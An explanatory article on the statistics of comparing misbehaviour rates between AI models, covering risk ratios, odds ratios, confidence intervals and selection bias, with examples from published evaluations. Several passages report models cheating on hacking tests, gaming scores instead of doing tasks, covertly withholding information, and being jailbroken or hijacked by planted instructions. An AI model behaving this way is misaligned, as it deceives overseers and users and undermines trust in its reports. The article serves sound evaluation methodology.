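# Interpreting risk ratios between AI models when the baseline rate is low

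## Rates, risk ratios and baselines

A risk ratio is the rate of an event in one group divided by its rate in another. In AI evaluations, the groups are usually the responses of two models, and the event is a behaviour that developers want to be rare, such as deceiving a user or cheating on a task. The rate in the denominator is the baseline rate, which often comes from an older version, a competitor, or the same model before a change in training. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal, and a ratio of 3 means the behaviour is three times as frequent as in the baseline. When the baseline rate is low, the ratio can be large even though both models rarely show the behaviour, and it may be based on only a handful of observed cases.

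The risk ratio, also called relative risk, comes from epidemiology. Researchers divide the rate of a disease among people exposed to something by the rate among people who were not. Epidemiologists tend to judge causes by ratios and public-health impact by differences. Poole's *On the Origin of Risk Relativism* traces this habit to a 1959 paper on smoking by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues. A cohort study of American men from those years shows how differently the two measures can rank the same risks. Per 100,000 men a year, lung cancer killed 104 smokers and 10 non-smokers, a ratio of 10.7 when calculated before rounding. Coronary artery disease killed 879 and 516, a ratio of only 1.7. But the difference was 94 deaths for lung cancer and 363 for coronary disease. The lung cancer ratio was much higher largely because non-smokers so rarely died of lung cancer. Poole conjectures that neglect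 of the difference delayed agreement that smoking causes heart disease.

Risk ratios are now common in AI. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported a roughly 30-fold drop in covert actions after special training of two models. Covert actions are those in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to a task.

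### Measuring a behaviour rate

An evaluator starts with a set of questions, tasks or whole conversations in which the behaviour could occur. The model responds to each of these prompts one or more times. A language model normally picks each next piece of text at random from a weighted list, so the same prompt can produce the behaviour on one try and not on the next. A grader then labels each response as showing the behaviour or not. The grader may be a person, a program that looks for fixed signs, or another language model following written instructions. Each response that shows the behaviour is an event, and the rate is the number of events divided by the number of responses.

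OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes such a measurement for disallowed content. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI randomly sampled past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, from users who allow that use of their data. It replaced the last reply in each conversation with a new one from GPT-5.6 Sol and labelled the new replies automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from the new model would break OpenAI's harassment policy. OpenAI cautions that the labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviours.

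A rate can count whole runs of a task instead of single replies. AISI, the British government's AI security institute, does this in its tests of hacking skill. A language model grader read the full sequence of reasoning and actions in each run and marked whether the tested model had cheated at any point. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's count as 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. AISI checked the grader against cheating that people had identified by hand, but still treats the rates as lower bounds because the grader may have missed some cases.

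So a rate is specific to the model, prompts and grader used. The same system card also reports tests on prompts that OpenAI picked because earlier models handled them badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates on these prompts do not represent ordinary traffic.

In *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviewers of medical trials, Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) call the proportion of people who have an event a "risk" and try to reserve "rate" for events per unit of time. AI evaluators call the proportion a "rate", but still use the medical terms "risk ratio" and "risk difference".

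### Three ways to compare two rates

Take an invented example. An evaluator samples 2,000 responses from each of two models, A and B, and the grader finds these counts:

| | Event | No event | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 1,996 | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| Model B | 12 | 1,988 | 2,000 | 0.6% |

Model A supplies the baseline rate. The risk ratio is B's rate divided by the baseline rate:

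0.006 ÷ 0.002 = 3

If model B shows the behaviour three times as often as model A, its rate is 200% higher, because tripling adds twice the original amount. Readers who see "3 times" and "200%" together may take them for separate findings. If B is the baseline instead, the ratio is one third.

The risk difference is B's rate minus the baseline rate:

0.006 − 0.002 = 0.004

That is 0.4 percentage points, or 4 more events in every 1,000 responses. (Calling it "0.4%" invites confusion, because a reader could take it for a relative increase of 0.4%.)

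The odds ratio needs one more step. The odds of an event are the rate divided by one minus the rate, which comes to the same as events divided by non-events. For model A the odds are 4/1,996 and for model B 12/1,988, so the odds ratio is

(12 ÷ 1,988) ÷ (4 ÷ 1,996) = 3.01

This odds ratio is almost the same as the risk ratio, as it always is for rare events, because nearly all responses are non-events and dividing by their number is almost the same as dividing by the total. For common events the two measures differ more. If model A showed the behaviour in 20% of responses and model B in 60%, the risk ratio would still be 3, but the odds would be 0.25 and 1.5, and the odds ratio 6. Odds ratios appear in evaluation reports mostly because logistic regression, a standard method for modelling yes-or-no outcomes, produces them. Higgins and colleagues warn that medical authors quite often present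 an odds ratio as if it were a risk ratio, which exaggerates the effect. At a rate of 0.2%, the two ratios are so close that the mistake is harmless.

The choice of which outcome to count as the event matters far more. If the evaluator counted acceptable responses instead, model B would have 1,988 and model A 1,996. The risk ratio would be 0.996, which hides the tripling in unacceptable responses. With this switch, the risk difference only changes sign and the odds ratio becomes its reciprocal. As a rule of thumb for risk ratios, Higgins and colleagues suggest counting the less common state as the event. Evaluators of rare misbehaviour already do this, though it means they use the version of the ratio that can grow large.

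No rate can exceed 100%, so a risk ratio can't exceed one divided by the baseline rate. For model A's 0.2%, the maximum is 500. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, a Bulgarian news report from December 2026, gives figures from the security company Gray Swan on how often models game a score instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Claude's rate is about 5 times Astra's but only 3.3 percentage points higher, while Gemini's is only 1.2 times Grok's but 11.9 points higher. The maximum possible ratio is 125 with Astra as the baseline and just under 1.6 with Gemini as the baseline.

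The risk difference isn't sufficient on its own either, because its importance can depend on the baseline. In an example from Higgins and colleagues, a difference of 2 percentage points may be a trivial change from 58% to 60% or a potentially important one from 1% to 3%. Similarly, a ratio of 0.75 may describe a fall from 80% to 60% or from 4% to 3%. Both measures can be calculated from the two rates, but the rates can't be recovered from either measure alone.

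### Noise, intervals and the logarithmic scale

The 0.2% for model A is an estimate of the true rate, the share of responses containing the event that the evaluator would find by sampling indefinitely from the same model under the same conditions. If the true rate is exactly 0.2%, a run of 2,000 independent responses yields 4 events on average, but only about one run in five yields exactly 4. Roughly four runs in five yield between 2 and 6. This variation is sampling noise, and it affects both rates in a ratio.

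*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that error bars were still largely missing from question-and-answer tests of language models, though the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models was a recent exception.

The usual remedy is a confidence interval, a range of values around the estimate. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains it as the result of many tests. Each test takes one possible value of the true risk ratio (1, 1.5, 2 and so on) and measures how unusual the observed data would be if that value were correct. A 95% interval contains the values that a test at the 5% level does not reject. The statistician Jerzy Neyman proposed this construction because, if evaluators repeatedly drew new samples and computed new intervals, and the method's assumptions held, 95% of the intervals would on average contain the true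 value.

The share of intervals that contain the true value is the method's coverage. A method designed for 95% coverage may achieve less, for instance because it relies on an approximation that fails for small counts or because the responses were not independent. It may also achieve more, in which case its intervals are wider than necessary. Coverage describes the method, but people regularly misapply it to a single result. Greenland and colleagues give the example of an interval from 0.72 to 2.88. The true value either lies in that interval or does not, and the 95% is not the probability that it does. Calculating that probability requires further assumptions, made before seeing the data, about which values are plausible.

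A risk ratio interval of 0.72 to 2.88 looks lopsided, but it is symmetric in terms of multiplication. Its centre is 1.44, since the lower end is half of that and the upper end is double. The arithmetic midpoint is higher, at 1.80. Ratios have this shape because all decreases fall between 0 and 1, while increases can run from 1 to infinity. Ordinary averaging goes wrong for the same reason. If a behaviour triples in one test and falls to a third in another, the two results should cancel, but the average of 3 and 1/3 is about 1.67, which looks like an increase.

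Statisticians work with the natural logarithm of the risk ratio. The logarithm of 1 is 0, that of 3 is 1.10 and that of 1/3 is −1.10, so tripling and cutting to a third are equally far from no change and average to 0. Taking logarithms also turns the division into a subtraction, since the log of the risk ratio is the log of model B's rate minus the log of model A's. This makes the noise easier to calculate, because each model contributes a separate part. Over repeated samples, estimates of the log ratio also follow a bell curve more closely than estimates of the ratio itself. An evaluator computes the confidence interval on the log scale, then converts its two ends back to ratios.

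### Low rates and low counts

People who distrust a ratio on a low baseline may have either of two worries in mind. A low rate makes a ratio look dramatic, because a small absolute change is a large multiple of a small number. A low event count makes a ratio unreliable, because a few events more or fewer would change it a good deal. The two often occur together, as they do in the invented example, but they need not:

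| Model A | Model B | Rates | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 2,000 | 12 of 2,000 | 0.2% and 0.6% | 3 | 0.4 points |
| 4,000 of 2,000,000 | 12,000 of 2,000,000 | 0.2% and 0.6% | 3 | 0.4 points |
| 4 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 20% and 60% | 3 | 40 points |

With two million independent responses per model, chance typically moves model A's count of 4,000 events by about 60, or less than 2%, so the tripling is beyond reasonable doubt. Whether 4 extra events per 1,000 responses matter depends on the harm each one does and on how many responses the model will give. With 20 responses per model, a true change of 40 percentage points would matter to almost anyone, but the evidence for it is 16 events in total, the same number as in the original sample of 2,000.

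A larger sample reduces the uncertainty that comes from counting few events, but when the baseline rate is low, even a large relative increase can be small in absolute terms. In the GPT-5.6 evaluation, OpenAI found that disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% of replies to 0.07%, and that the rise was statistically significant. The test was lenient, since its threshold allows false positives in up to one in ten comparisons where nothing has changed, and OpenAI did not adjust for testing several categories at once. Even if the rise is real, it amounts to 2 more such replies in every 10,000, and OpenAI judged that the absolute rate remained low and the model's overall risk was about the same.

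A percentage alone doesn't show whether a baseline is merely low or also based on very few events. A rate of 0.8% can come from 1 event in 125 runs or from 80 in 10,000. As baselines, both limit the risk ratio to at most 125 and turn small absolute increases into large ratios, but one more event would double the rate in the smaller sample and raise it only to 0.81% in the larger.

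## Choosing which rates to divide

Apart from chance, much of a ratio's size depends on what the evaluator counts, which prompts they use and which model they put in the denominator. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which AI system is safer come from comparing rates that measure different things, or that measure the intended thing badly. They study the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which testers get a system to do what it should refuse, but the same problem can arise with any behaviour rate.

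### The unit and the prompts

The invented counts of 4 and 12 are numbers of responses that showed the behaviour. Suppose that each model's 2,000 responses came from 200 prompts with ten responses each, and that the evaluator counts the prompts that produced the behaviour at least once. Model A's 4 responses may have come from 4 different prompts, and model B's 12 from only 3. A's rate per prompt is then 2% and B's is 1.5%, so the risk ratio falls from 3 to 0.75. Both ratios are correct, because B showed the behaviour in more responses than A but on fewer prompts.

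Larger units change the ratio even if the events don't bunch together. If each response has the same independent chance p of containing the event, the chance that at least one of k responses contains it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the two models this gives:

| Responses per unit | Model A | Model B | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3 |
| 10 | 1.98% | 5.84% | 2.95 |
| 100 | 18.1% | 45.2% | 2.49 |
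| 1,000 | 86.5% | 99.8% | 1.15 |

Counting conversations of ten replies barely changes the ratio. But among users who each receive 1,000 replies, nearly everyone sees the behaviour with either model, so the ratio is close to 1. Giving the models unequal numbers of tries distorts the comparison more. If an evaluator gave model A ten tries per prompt and model B one, and counted a prompt if any try produced the behaviour, they would count 1.98% of prompts for A and 0.6% for B. Model A would look more than three times as bad, although B is three times as likely to produce the behaviour on each try.

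The mix of prompts can matter just as much. Two models might each show a behaviour on 0.1% of ordinary prompts, while on prompts written to provoke it, one shows it 1% of the time and the other 10%. The risk ratio is then 9.2 if half the test prompts are written to provoke the behaviour, but 1.8 if only 1% are.

A model can behave very differently on two sets of prompts that seem to test the same thing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, tested a model from the Chinese company Z.ai on two kinds of hacking task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of the 30 requests that plainly stated a malicious purpose, but none of the 10 tasks that involved building working exploits without that framing. A ratio of refusal rates from one set would be a poor guide to the ratio on the other.

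Some attack prompts also work better on one model than on another. An upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the attacks from earlier tests much better than its predecessor, but CAISI measured a far higher success rate with new attacks developed specifically for it. A ratio based only on the old attacks would have made the new version look safer than it was against an attacker who adapts. In its evaluation of GLM-5.2, CAISI used a development set to pick the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model and type of task, then measured success on a separate test set, so the models faced different attacks. Giving every model the same attacks keeps the prompts equal, while picking the best attack for each comes closer to keeping the attacker's effort equal. Both methods are defensible, but they can produce quite different ratios.

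### Counting answers or refusals

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025 shows how much depends on which outcome counts as the event. Its testers sent models overtly malicious requests together with a common jailbreaking technique, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. NIST reported that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, responded to 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. If a response is the event, the risk ratio is

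0.94 ÷ 0.08 = 11.75

If a refusal is the event, and everything that was not a response counts as a refusal, the rates are 6% and 92%. The US models then refused about 15 times as often as R1-0528. The odds ratio is larger than either:

(0.94 ÷ 0.06) ÷ (0.08 ÷ 0.92) = 180

The odds ratio is the product of the other two numbers (11.75 × 15.33 = 180). It stays close to the risk ratio only when both rates are low, and *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta‐analysis* gives below about 10% as an example. The US models' 8% meets this condition but R1-0528's 94% does not, so the odds ratio is about 15 times the risk ratio. Cornfield proposed the odds ratio in 1951 only as a good approximation to the risk ratio, so it would not serve its original purpose here.

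The rule of thumb from Higgins and colleagues, to count the less common state, doesn't give a single answer here because responding is less common for the US models and refusing is less common for R1-0528. The choice also affects how large an improvement appears. If DeepSeek's next version responded to 88% of the requests instead of 94%, responses would fall by about 6%, while refusals would double.

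Evaluators must also decide how serious a case must be to count. In its GLM-5.2 tests, CAISI counted a response only if a grader scored it as "fully compliant". It separately measured how much relevant detail the responses contained, because a model may answer a jailbroken request without providing anything useful. On the malicious hacking requests, the best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in GLM-5.2's responses. A looser cut-off can eliminate the difference between two models' rates. Suppose model A produced 4 clear events and 36 borderline cases in 2,000 responses, while model B produced 12 clear events and 28 borderline cases in the same number. Including the borderline cases gives each model 40 events and lowers the ratio from 3 to 1, even if the grader made no mistakes.

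### Ratios from different baselines

The US models complied with 8% of the prompts, so the maximum possible risk ratio was 12.5. R1-0528 complied with 94%, for a ratio of 11.75. If the baseline were 0.1%, the maximum would be 1,000, and a model with a ratio of 11.75 would comply with only about 1.2% of the prompts. The same ratio can therefore describe a model that complies with almost every prompt or with very few.

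When a model's rate is near 100%, the risk ratio depends mostly on the baseline rate. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports response rates to jailbreak prompts of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the US models. The ratio could therefore be from about 8 (95/12) to 20 (100/5), even though DeepSeek's rate varies by only 5 points.

The effect of the baseline follows from a little algebra. Write p₀ for the baseline rate and Δ for the risk difference. The other model's rate is p₀ + Δ, so

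risk ratio = (p₀ + Δ) ÷ p₀ = 1 + Δ ÷ p₀

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, use this formula with a correct answer as the event. They asked language models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and compared each model's accuracy when a superficial cue, such as which river is more famous, did or did not point to the right answer. The same absolute gain in accuracy produces a larger ratio in a model that does badly without the cue. They therefore compare the ratios for different cues within one model and warn against comparing them across models.

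When the event is misbehaviour, the same absolute increase produces a larger risk ratio in a safer model, because its baseline rate is lower. Suppose a change in training adds 4 events per 1,000 responses (0.4 percentage points) to each of three models. The ratio is 3 for the model with a baseline of 0.2%, 1.2 for the one at 2%, and 1.02 for the one at 20%. A table of these ratios would make the change look most harmful in the model that misbehaved least.

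### One baseline model or several

The jailbreak ratio of 11.75 is close to the "12 times more likely" figure from the same DeepSeek evaluation, but that figure is for agent hijacking. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, and an attacker hijacks it by planting malicious instructions in the material it works with. NIST called the figure an average, but its announcement did not include the two rates, the number of attempts or an explanation of what was averaged.

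A rate can't exceed 100%, so if 12 is one average rate divided by another, the US average was at most 8.3%. If 12 is an average of several ratios, at least one of the US rates must have been 8.3% or lower, but the others could have been higher.

News reports give rates for some individual tasks. Ticong writes that DeepSeek's R1 tried to pass on two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for US models, a ratio of about 9. NIST's claim is about the R1-0528 version. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that a third DeepSeek model, V3.1, produced phishing emails in 48% of hijack attempts in one set of tests, and the leading US model produced none. Dividing 48% by zero gives no finite ratio, so an average of ratios that included this task would not be finite either.

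The averaging method can change the result a great deal even when no rate is zero. Suppose a model shows a behaviour in 12% of responses, and three reference models show it in 0.5%, 2% and 5%. The separate risk ratios are 24, 6 and 2.4. To get a single number, an evaluator could take the ordinary mean of these ratios, or their geometric mean (the cube root of their product), which is the same as averaging on the log scale. The evaluator could also average the reference rates first, which gives 2.5%, and divide 12% by that. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the lowest reference rate at 0.1% instead of 0.5%.

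| Method | Best reference model at 0.5% | Best reference model at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ratios | 10.8 | 42.8 |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| Ratio to the mean baseline rate | 4.8 | 5.1 |

The results of the three methods always fall in the same order unless the reference models have equal rates. The mean of the ratios is the hardest to defend. It quadruples when one reference model's rate changes by 0.4 percentage points, and it depends on which model's rate is the numerator. Inverting the three ratios before averaging them gives 0.21, or one in 4.8, but a consistent method would give one in 10.8. The geometric mean is consistent in this way. The ratio to the mean baseline rate compares the model with a reference model picked at random, which is probably what most readers understand by "than US models".

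Pooling all the reference models' responses resembles the third method, but it weights each model by its number of responses. If the model with the 0.5% rate has 8,000 responses and the other two have 1,000 each, the pooled baseline is 1.1% and the ratio is 10.9.

An evaluator who compares against one model avoids averaging but has to choose the model. A Cloud Security Alliance post about tests by the company Enkrypt AI describes DeepSeek's R1 as 3 times more biased than Claude 3 Opus, 4 times more vulnerable to generating insecure code than OpenAI's o1 and 4 times more toxic than GPT-4o. Because the baseline changes with each behaviour, a reader can't tell whether R1 compares worst on bias, code or toxicity, or whether each rival was picked because it gave the largest ratio. Fixing a rule for choosing the baseline in advance removes that second doubt. When CAISI later compared the cost of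 DeepSeek V4 with that of a US model, it excluded US models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token. An evaluator could choose a baseline for a behaviour rate in a similar way, for instance by taking the most capable model in the same price range.

### Ratio or difference

The choice between a ratio and a difference affects what an evaluator can predict, as well as how alarmed readers feel. Suppose models A and B can misbehave only when a prompt gives them an opening, and one test prompt in 100 does. If A misbehaves on 20% of those prompts and B on 60%, their overall rates are 0.2% and 0.6%. In ordinary use, where perhaps one prompt in 1,000 gives an opening, the rates drop to 0.02% and 0.06%. The ratio is still 3, but the difference is a tenth as large. The strongest argument for ratios is that evaluators can use a test with many openings to predict the ratio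 in ordinary use, though not the rates themselves.

Under another assumption, the difference between the two rates stays the same across prompts. Suppose model B is the same as model A except for a fault that adds the behaviour to 0.4% of responses, whatever the prompt. On prompts where A's rate is 2% instead of 0.2%, B's is 2.4% instead of 0.6%. The difference is still 0.4 percentage points, but the ratio has dropped from 3 to 1.2.

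The difference between two rates also shows how much extra harm to expect. Over 10 million responses, a difference of 0.4 percentage points means 40,000 extra events. A ratio of 3 could mean the same 40,000 if the baseline is 0.2%, or only 40 if it is 2 in a million. But the difference has to be measured under the conditions in which people will use the model. The 86-point gap in the DeepSeek jailbreak test means 86 more responses per 100 malicious, jailbroken requests, so the harm depends on how many of those requests people send.

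Medicine has debated this for longer. Doctors generally assume that a treatment's relative risk is the same for all patients, so those at highest risk gain most in absolute terms. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009) argue in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment* that neither this assumption nor its rival, a constant odds ratio, has a theoretical basis. They propose a curve on which patients at moderate risk gain most. Prompts could plausibly work similarly. If no model fails on the mildest prompts and every model fails on the harshest, the difference between two models' failure rates will be largest somewhere in the middle, and the ratio will approach 1 as the baseline nears 100%.

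Researchers have often considered risk differences less stable across studies than ratios. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes of the risk difference, relative risk*, note that others have challenged the arguments for this view. Tests of whether an effect is the same in every study can be expected to reject that hypothesis more often for differences than for odds ratios, so counting rejections can't settle which measure is more stable.

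The DeepSeek figures show how much depends on the assumption. Take the 94% and 8% from the jailbreak test and predict R1-0528's rate in two new settings, where the US models would respond to 0.1% or 20% of requests:

| US rate in the new setting | Constant risk ratio | Constant risk difference | Constant odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 86.1% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 235% (impossible) | 106% (impossible) | 97.8% |

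Only a constant odds ratio always gives a predicted rate between 0% and 100%, which is one reason statisticians find it convenient, but the prediction can still be wrong. When both rates stay low, the choice between the risk ratio and the odds ratio hardly matters. For the invented models, if the baseline moves to 2%, model B's predicted rate is 6% under a constant risk ratio, 5.8% under a constant odds ratio, and 2.4% under a constant difference.

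Part of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, which asked models politically sensitive questions in English and Chinese, gives a rough test of whether the ratio or the difference between rates stays the same across languages. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) repeats the overall result, that DeepSeek models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading responses as US models. Ticong gives separate figures for V3.1, which repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party claims in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the US models. If that US range applies to both languages, both measures were higher in Chinese. The ratio was between 4 and 6, compared with 1.7 to 2.5 in English, and the difference was 9 or 10 points, compared with 2 or 3.

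An evaluator can run the same kind of check on other data by sorting the prompts into groups with different baseline rates and calculating the ratio and the difference in each group. If the ratios agree and the differences don't, that is some reason to expect the ratio to hold elsewhere. But the check needs many events. Models A and B have only 16 between them, so if the evaluator split those into four groups, chance alone could make the ratios disagree.

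## Why a few events make a ratio unstable

The ratio of 3 between models A and B comes from only 16 events. An evaluator can use the two event counts and the two sample sizes to estimate how far chance might have moved it. When events are rare, the sample sizes hardly affect that estimate.

### The variance of the log risk ratio

Suppose each of n responses contains the event with probability p, independently of the others. The number of events then has variance np(1 − p), where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The observed rate is that number divided by n, so its variance is p(1 − p)/n. For model A, with p = 0.002 and n = 2,000, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 0.1 percentage points, which is half of p.

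The next step is to move to the log scale. Over a short stretch the curve of the logarithm is nearly a straight line with slope 1/p, so a small error in the rate becomes an error about 1/p times as large in its logarithm. Variance is in squared units, so it grows by 1/p²:

variance of the log rate ≈ p(1 − p)/n × 1/p² = (1 − p)/(np)

Statisticians call this approximation the delta method, and Aho (2015), in *Derivation of a Confidence Interval for π1c × π2*, uses it to reach the same expression. The evaluator doesn't know p, but can substitute the observed rate, x events in n responses, which turns the expression into 1/x − 1/n. The log risk ratio is one log rate minus another, and the variances of independent quantities add up even when the quantities themselves are subtracted. With x₁ events in n₁ responses from model B, and x₀ in n₀ from the baseline model, the result is

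variance of the log risk ratio ≈ 1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₀ − 1/n₀

For the two invented models this gives

1/12 − 1/2,000 + 1/4 − 1/2,000 = 0.332

The square root, 0.576, is the standard error, an estimate of how much the log ratio typically varies between samples. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so an approximate 95% interval extends 1.13 either side of the log ratio. Converting back from logs means dividing and multiplying the ratio by 3.1, which gives an interval from 0.97 to 9.3. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no difference to a ninefold one.

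The two sample sizes contribute only 0.001 to this calculation. If the same 4 and 12 events had come from two million responses per model, the interval would still be 0.97 to 9.3. With 20 responses per model it would be narrower, at 1.2 to 7.7, because the rate of a behaviour that occurs in 60% of responses varies less in relative terms. When the baseline rate is low, a larger sample makes the ratio more precise only by producing more events.

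The following table applies the formula to a ratio of 3 with different event counts, in samples so large that the 1/n terms are negligible. The last two columns show what the ratio would have been with one fewer or one more baseline event.

| Events in A | Events in B | Approximate 95% interval | Ratio with one fewer event in A | Ratio with one more event in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.3 to 29 | not finite | 1.5 |
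| 4 | 12 | 0.97 to 9.3 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 30 | 1.5 to 6.1 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 300 | 2.4 to 3.8 | 3.03 | 2.97 |

A hundred times as many events shrinks the standard error by a factor of ten. The first row is only a rough guide, since the delta method assumes small errors and a count of 1 has an error about as large as itself. (The next section compares better ways to compute an interval.)

In every row, the baseline model, A, contributes three quarters of the variance because it has a third as many events as model B. Collecting ten times as many responses from B alone would therefore narrow the interval only slightly. With 4 events for A and 120 for B, the interval around a ratio of 3 would still run from 1.1 to 8.1.

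No fixed sample size is large enough for every behaviour, because any fixed size fails to guarantee a given relative accuracy once the two rates are low enough (Mendo, 2025, *Estimation of relative risk, odds ratio and their logarithms with guaranteed accuracy*). An evaluator can instead fix the number of events and keep sampling until that many have occurred. Mendo (2026), in *Efficient estimation of relative risk, odds ratio and their logarithms*, gives a procedure of this kind that keeps the typical error below a chosen percentage of the true ratio, whatever the rates are. For a target of 20% and true rates of 0.6% and 0.2%, it needs about 17,000 responses from each model on average, which contain about 136 events across both models. At rates ten times lower, it needs ten times as many responses but still about 136 events.

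### Skew and the average ratio

Removing one event from the baseline changes the ratio more than adding one does. If model A, the baseline, has 4 events and model B has 12 in the same number of trials, the ratio is 3. One more event for model A lowers it to 2.4, while one fewer raises it to 4. Two more lower it to 2, and two fewer raise it to 6. Model A's count would often change by two through chance alone. An extra event for model B raises the ratio only to 3.25. Over repeated samples, the estimates have a long tail of high values, mostly because the count in the denominator is small.

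An interval that ignores this skew can include impossible values. *The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk* (2022) describes calculating an interval by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors on the ordinary scale, then replacing a negative lower end with zero. For models A and B, this gives an interval from 0 to 6.4, but the true ratio cannot be zero because B has already shown 12 events. Climate researchers face the same problem when estimating how human influence changes the chance of severe weather. *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (2017) notes that intervals computed on the log scale often come closer to their intended coverage.

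The skew also affects the average. Over many repeated tests, the average baseline count would settle at its true value, but the average ratio would not settle at the true ratio, because the average of 1/x is larger than 1 divided by the average of x. Strictly, the ratio has no finite mean. The baseline count can be zero, which makes the ratio infinite or undefined, and even a rare infinite value makes the mean infinite. When an evaluator expects 3 baseline events, the chance of seeing none is e⁻³, or about 5%. With 4 expected, it is still nearly 2%.

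People tend to discard runs with a zero denominator, which makes the mean finite but usually leaves it too high. In *Revisiting Bias in Odds Ratios*, Foppa and Dahlgren (2021) simulated 100,000 medical studies with a true odds ratio of 2. When one of the two counts in the denominator averaged 5, they had to drop 834 studies, and the rest had a mean odds ratio of 3.16. When that count averaged 100, the mean was 2.04. A risk ratio between two models has only one noisy count in its denominator, so its bias is smaller. If the true rates of A and B are 0.2% and 0.6%, the true ratio is 3, but the average ratio in samples of 2,000 is about 4 after excluding runs with no baseline events.

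Foppa and Dahlgren nearly removed the bias by adding 1 to each count in the denominator. At the smallest sample size, the mean fell to 1.99 and the mean squared error from 16.2 to 4.0. For a risk ratio from equal samples, the same correction gives a mean equal to the true ratio times 1 − e^(−m), where m is the expected number of baseline events. With 4 expected events, the mean is less than 2% too low. For A and B, the corrected ratio is 12/5, or 2.4.

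This correction suits someone who will average many ratios. For a single comparison, though, the result depends on which model is the baseline. With B in the denominator, the corrected ratio is 4/13, which makes B's rate 3.25 times A's. An evaluator with one pair of counts probably does better to report the uncorrected ratio of 3 with its interval, because swapping the models gives exactly one third and inverts the interval.

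### The largest of many ratios

Evaluators usually test many behaviours at once, and readers notice the largest ratio. Suppose two models are identical, and the evaluator expects 3 events from each model for each behaviour. For any one behaviour, there is about a 15% chance that model B shows at least one event and at least three times as many as model A. In roughly a third of these cases, A shows no events at all. With ten independent behaviours, the chance that this happens for at least one of them is about 81%. If the evaluator would also report A tripling B, the chance rises to 97%.

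More events quickly reduce the problem. With 10 expected events per model instead of 3, B's count is at least triple A's about 1.8% of the time for a single behaviour, and 16% of the time for at least one of ten behaviours.

Selection also exaggerates real differences. Geneticists call this the winner's curse, because chance has usually helped the winning result. Reporting only statistically significant results has the same effect. Suppose model A produces 4 events in 2,000 responses. By the variance formula, the 95% interval excludes 1 only if model B produces at least 13 events in the same number of responses, a ratio of 3.25. If the true ratio is 2, every significant increase found with that baseline count overstates it by more than 60%.

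In a small study, noise often pushes an estimate over the significance threshold. Some researchers nevertheless conclude that an effect must be strong if it reached significance in so small a study, which *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* treats as a fallacy. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes the exaggeration of significant effects worse, as *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* found for brain imaging. If the evaluator of A and B tightened the threshold to allow for ten behaviours, model B would need 19 events instead of 13, and the smallest significant ratio would be 4.75.

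Larger samples also reduce overestimation. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes simulated genetic studies in which a smaller share of significant effects were badly overestimated with 300,000 people than with 30,000.

### Correcting for selection

The simplest remedy is to draw fresh samples for the behaviour with the largest ratio and report the ratio from those samples alone. Pooling them with the old samples keeps some of the luck that helped make the first ratio large. For example, if the two models have 4 and 12 events in the first test and 8 and 8 in the second, the pooled ratio is 1.67, but the ratio is 1 in the fresh samples, which are the only ones that weren't selected for showing a large ratio.

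*The projack* discusses ten genetic markers for the skin disease psoriasis, which were among the most significant of 480,000 in a study of 1,350 patients and 1,400 controls. In a second sample of 5,000 patients and 5,000 controls, all ten odds ratios were closer to 1. The largest, 2.78, fell comparatively little, so a striking first result need not be a fluke. Researchers who rely on inflated estimates are also more likely to plan follow-up studies that are too small, and then to declare that a real effect has failed to replicate.

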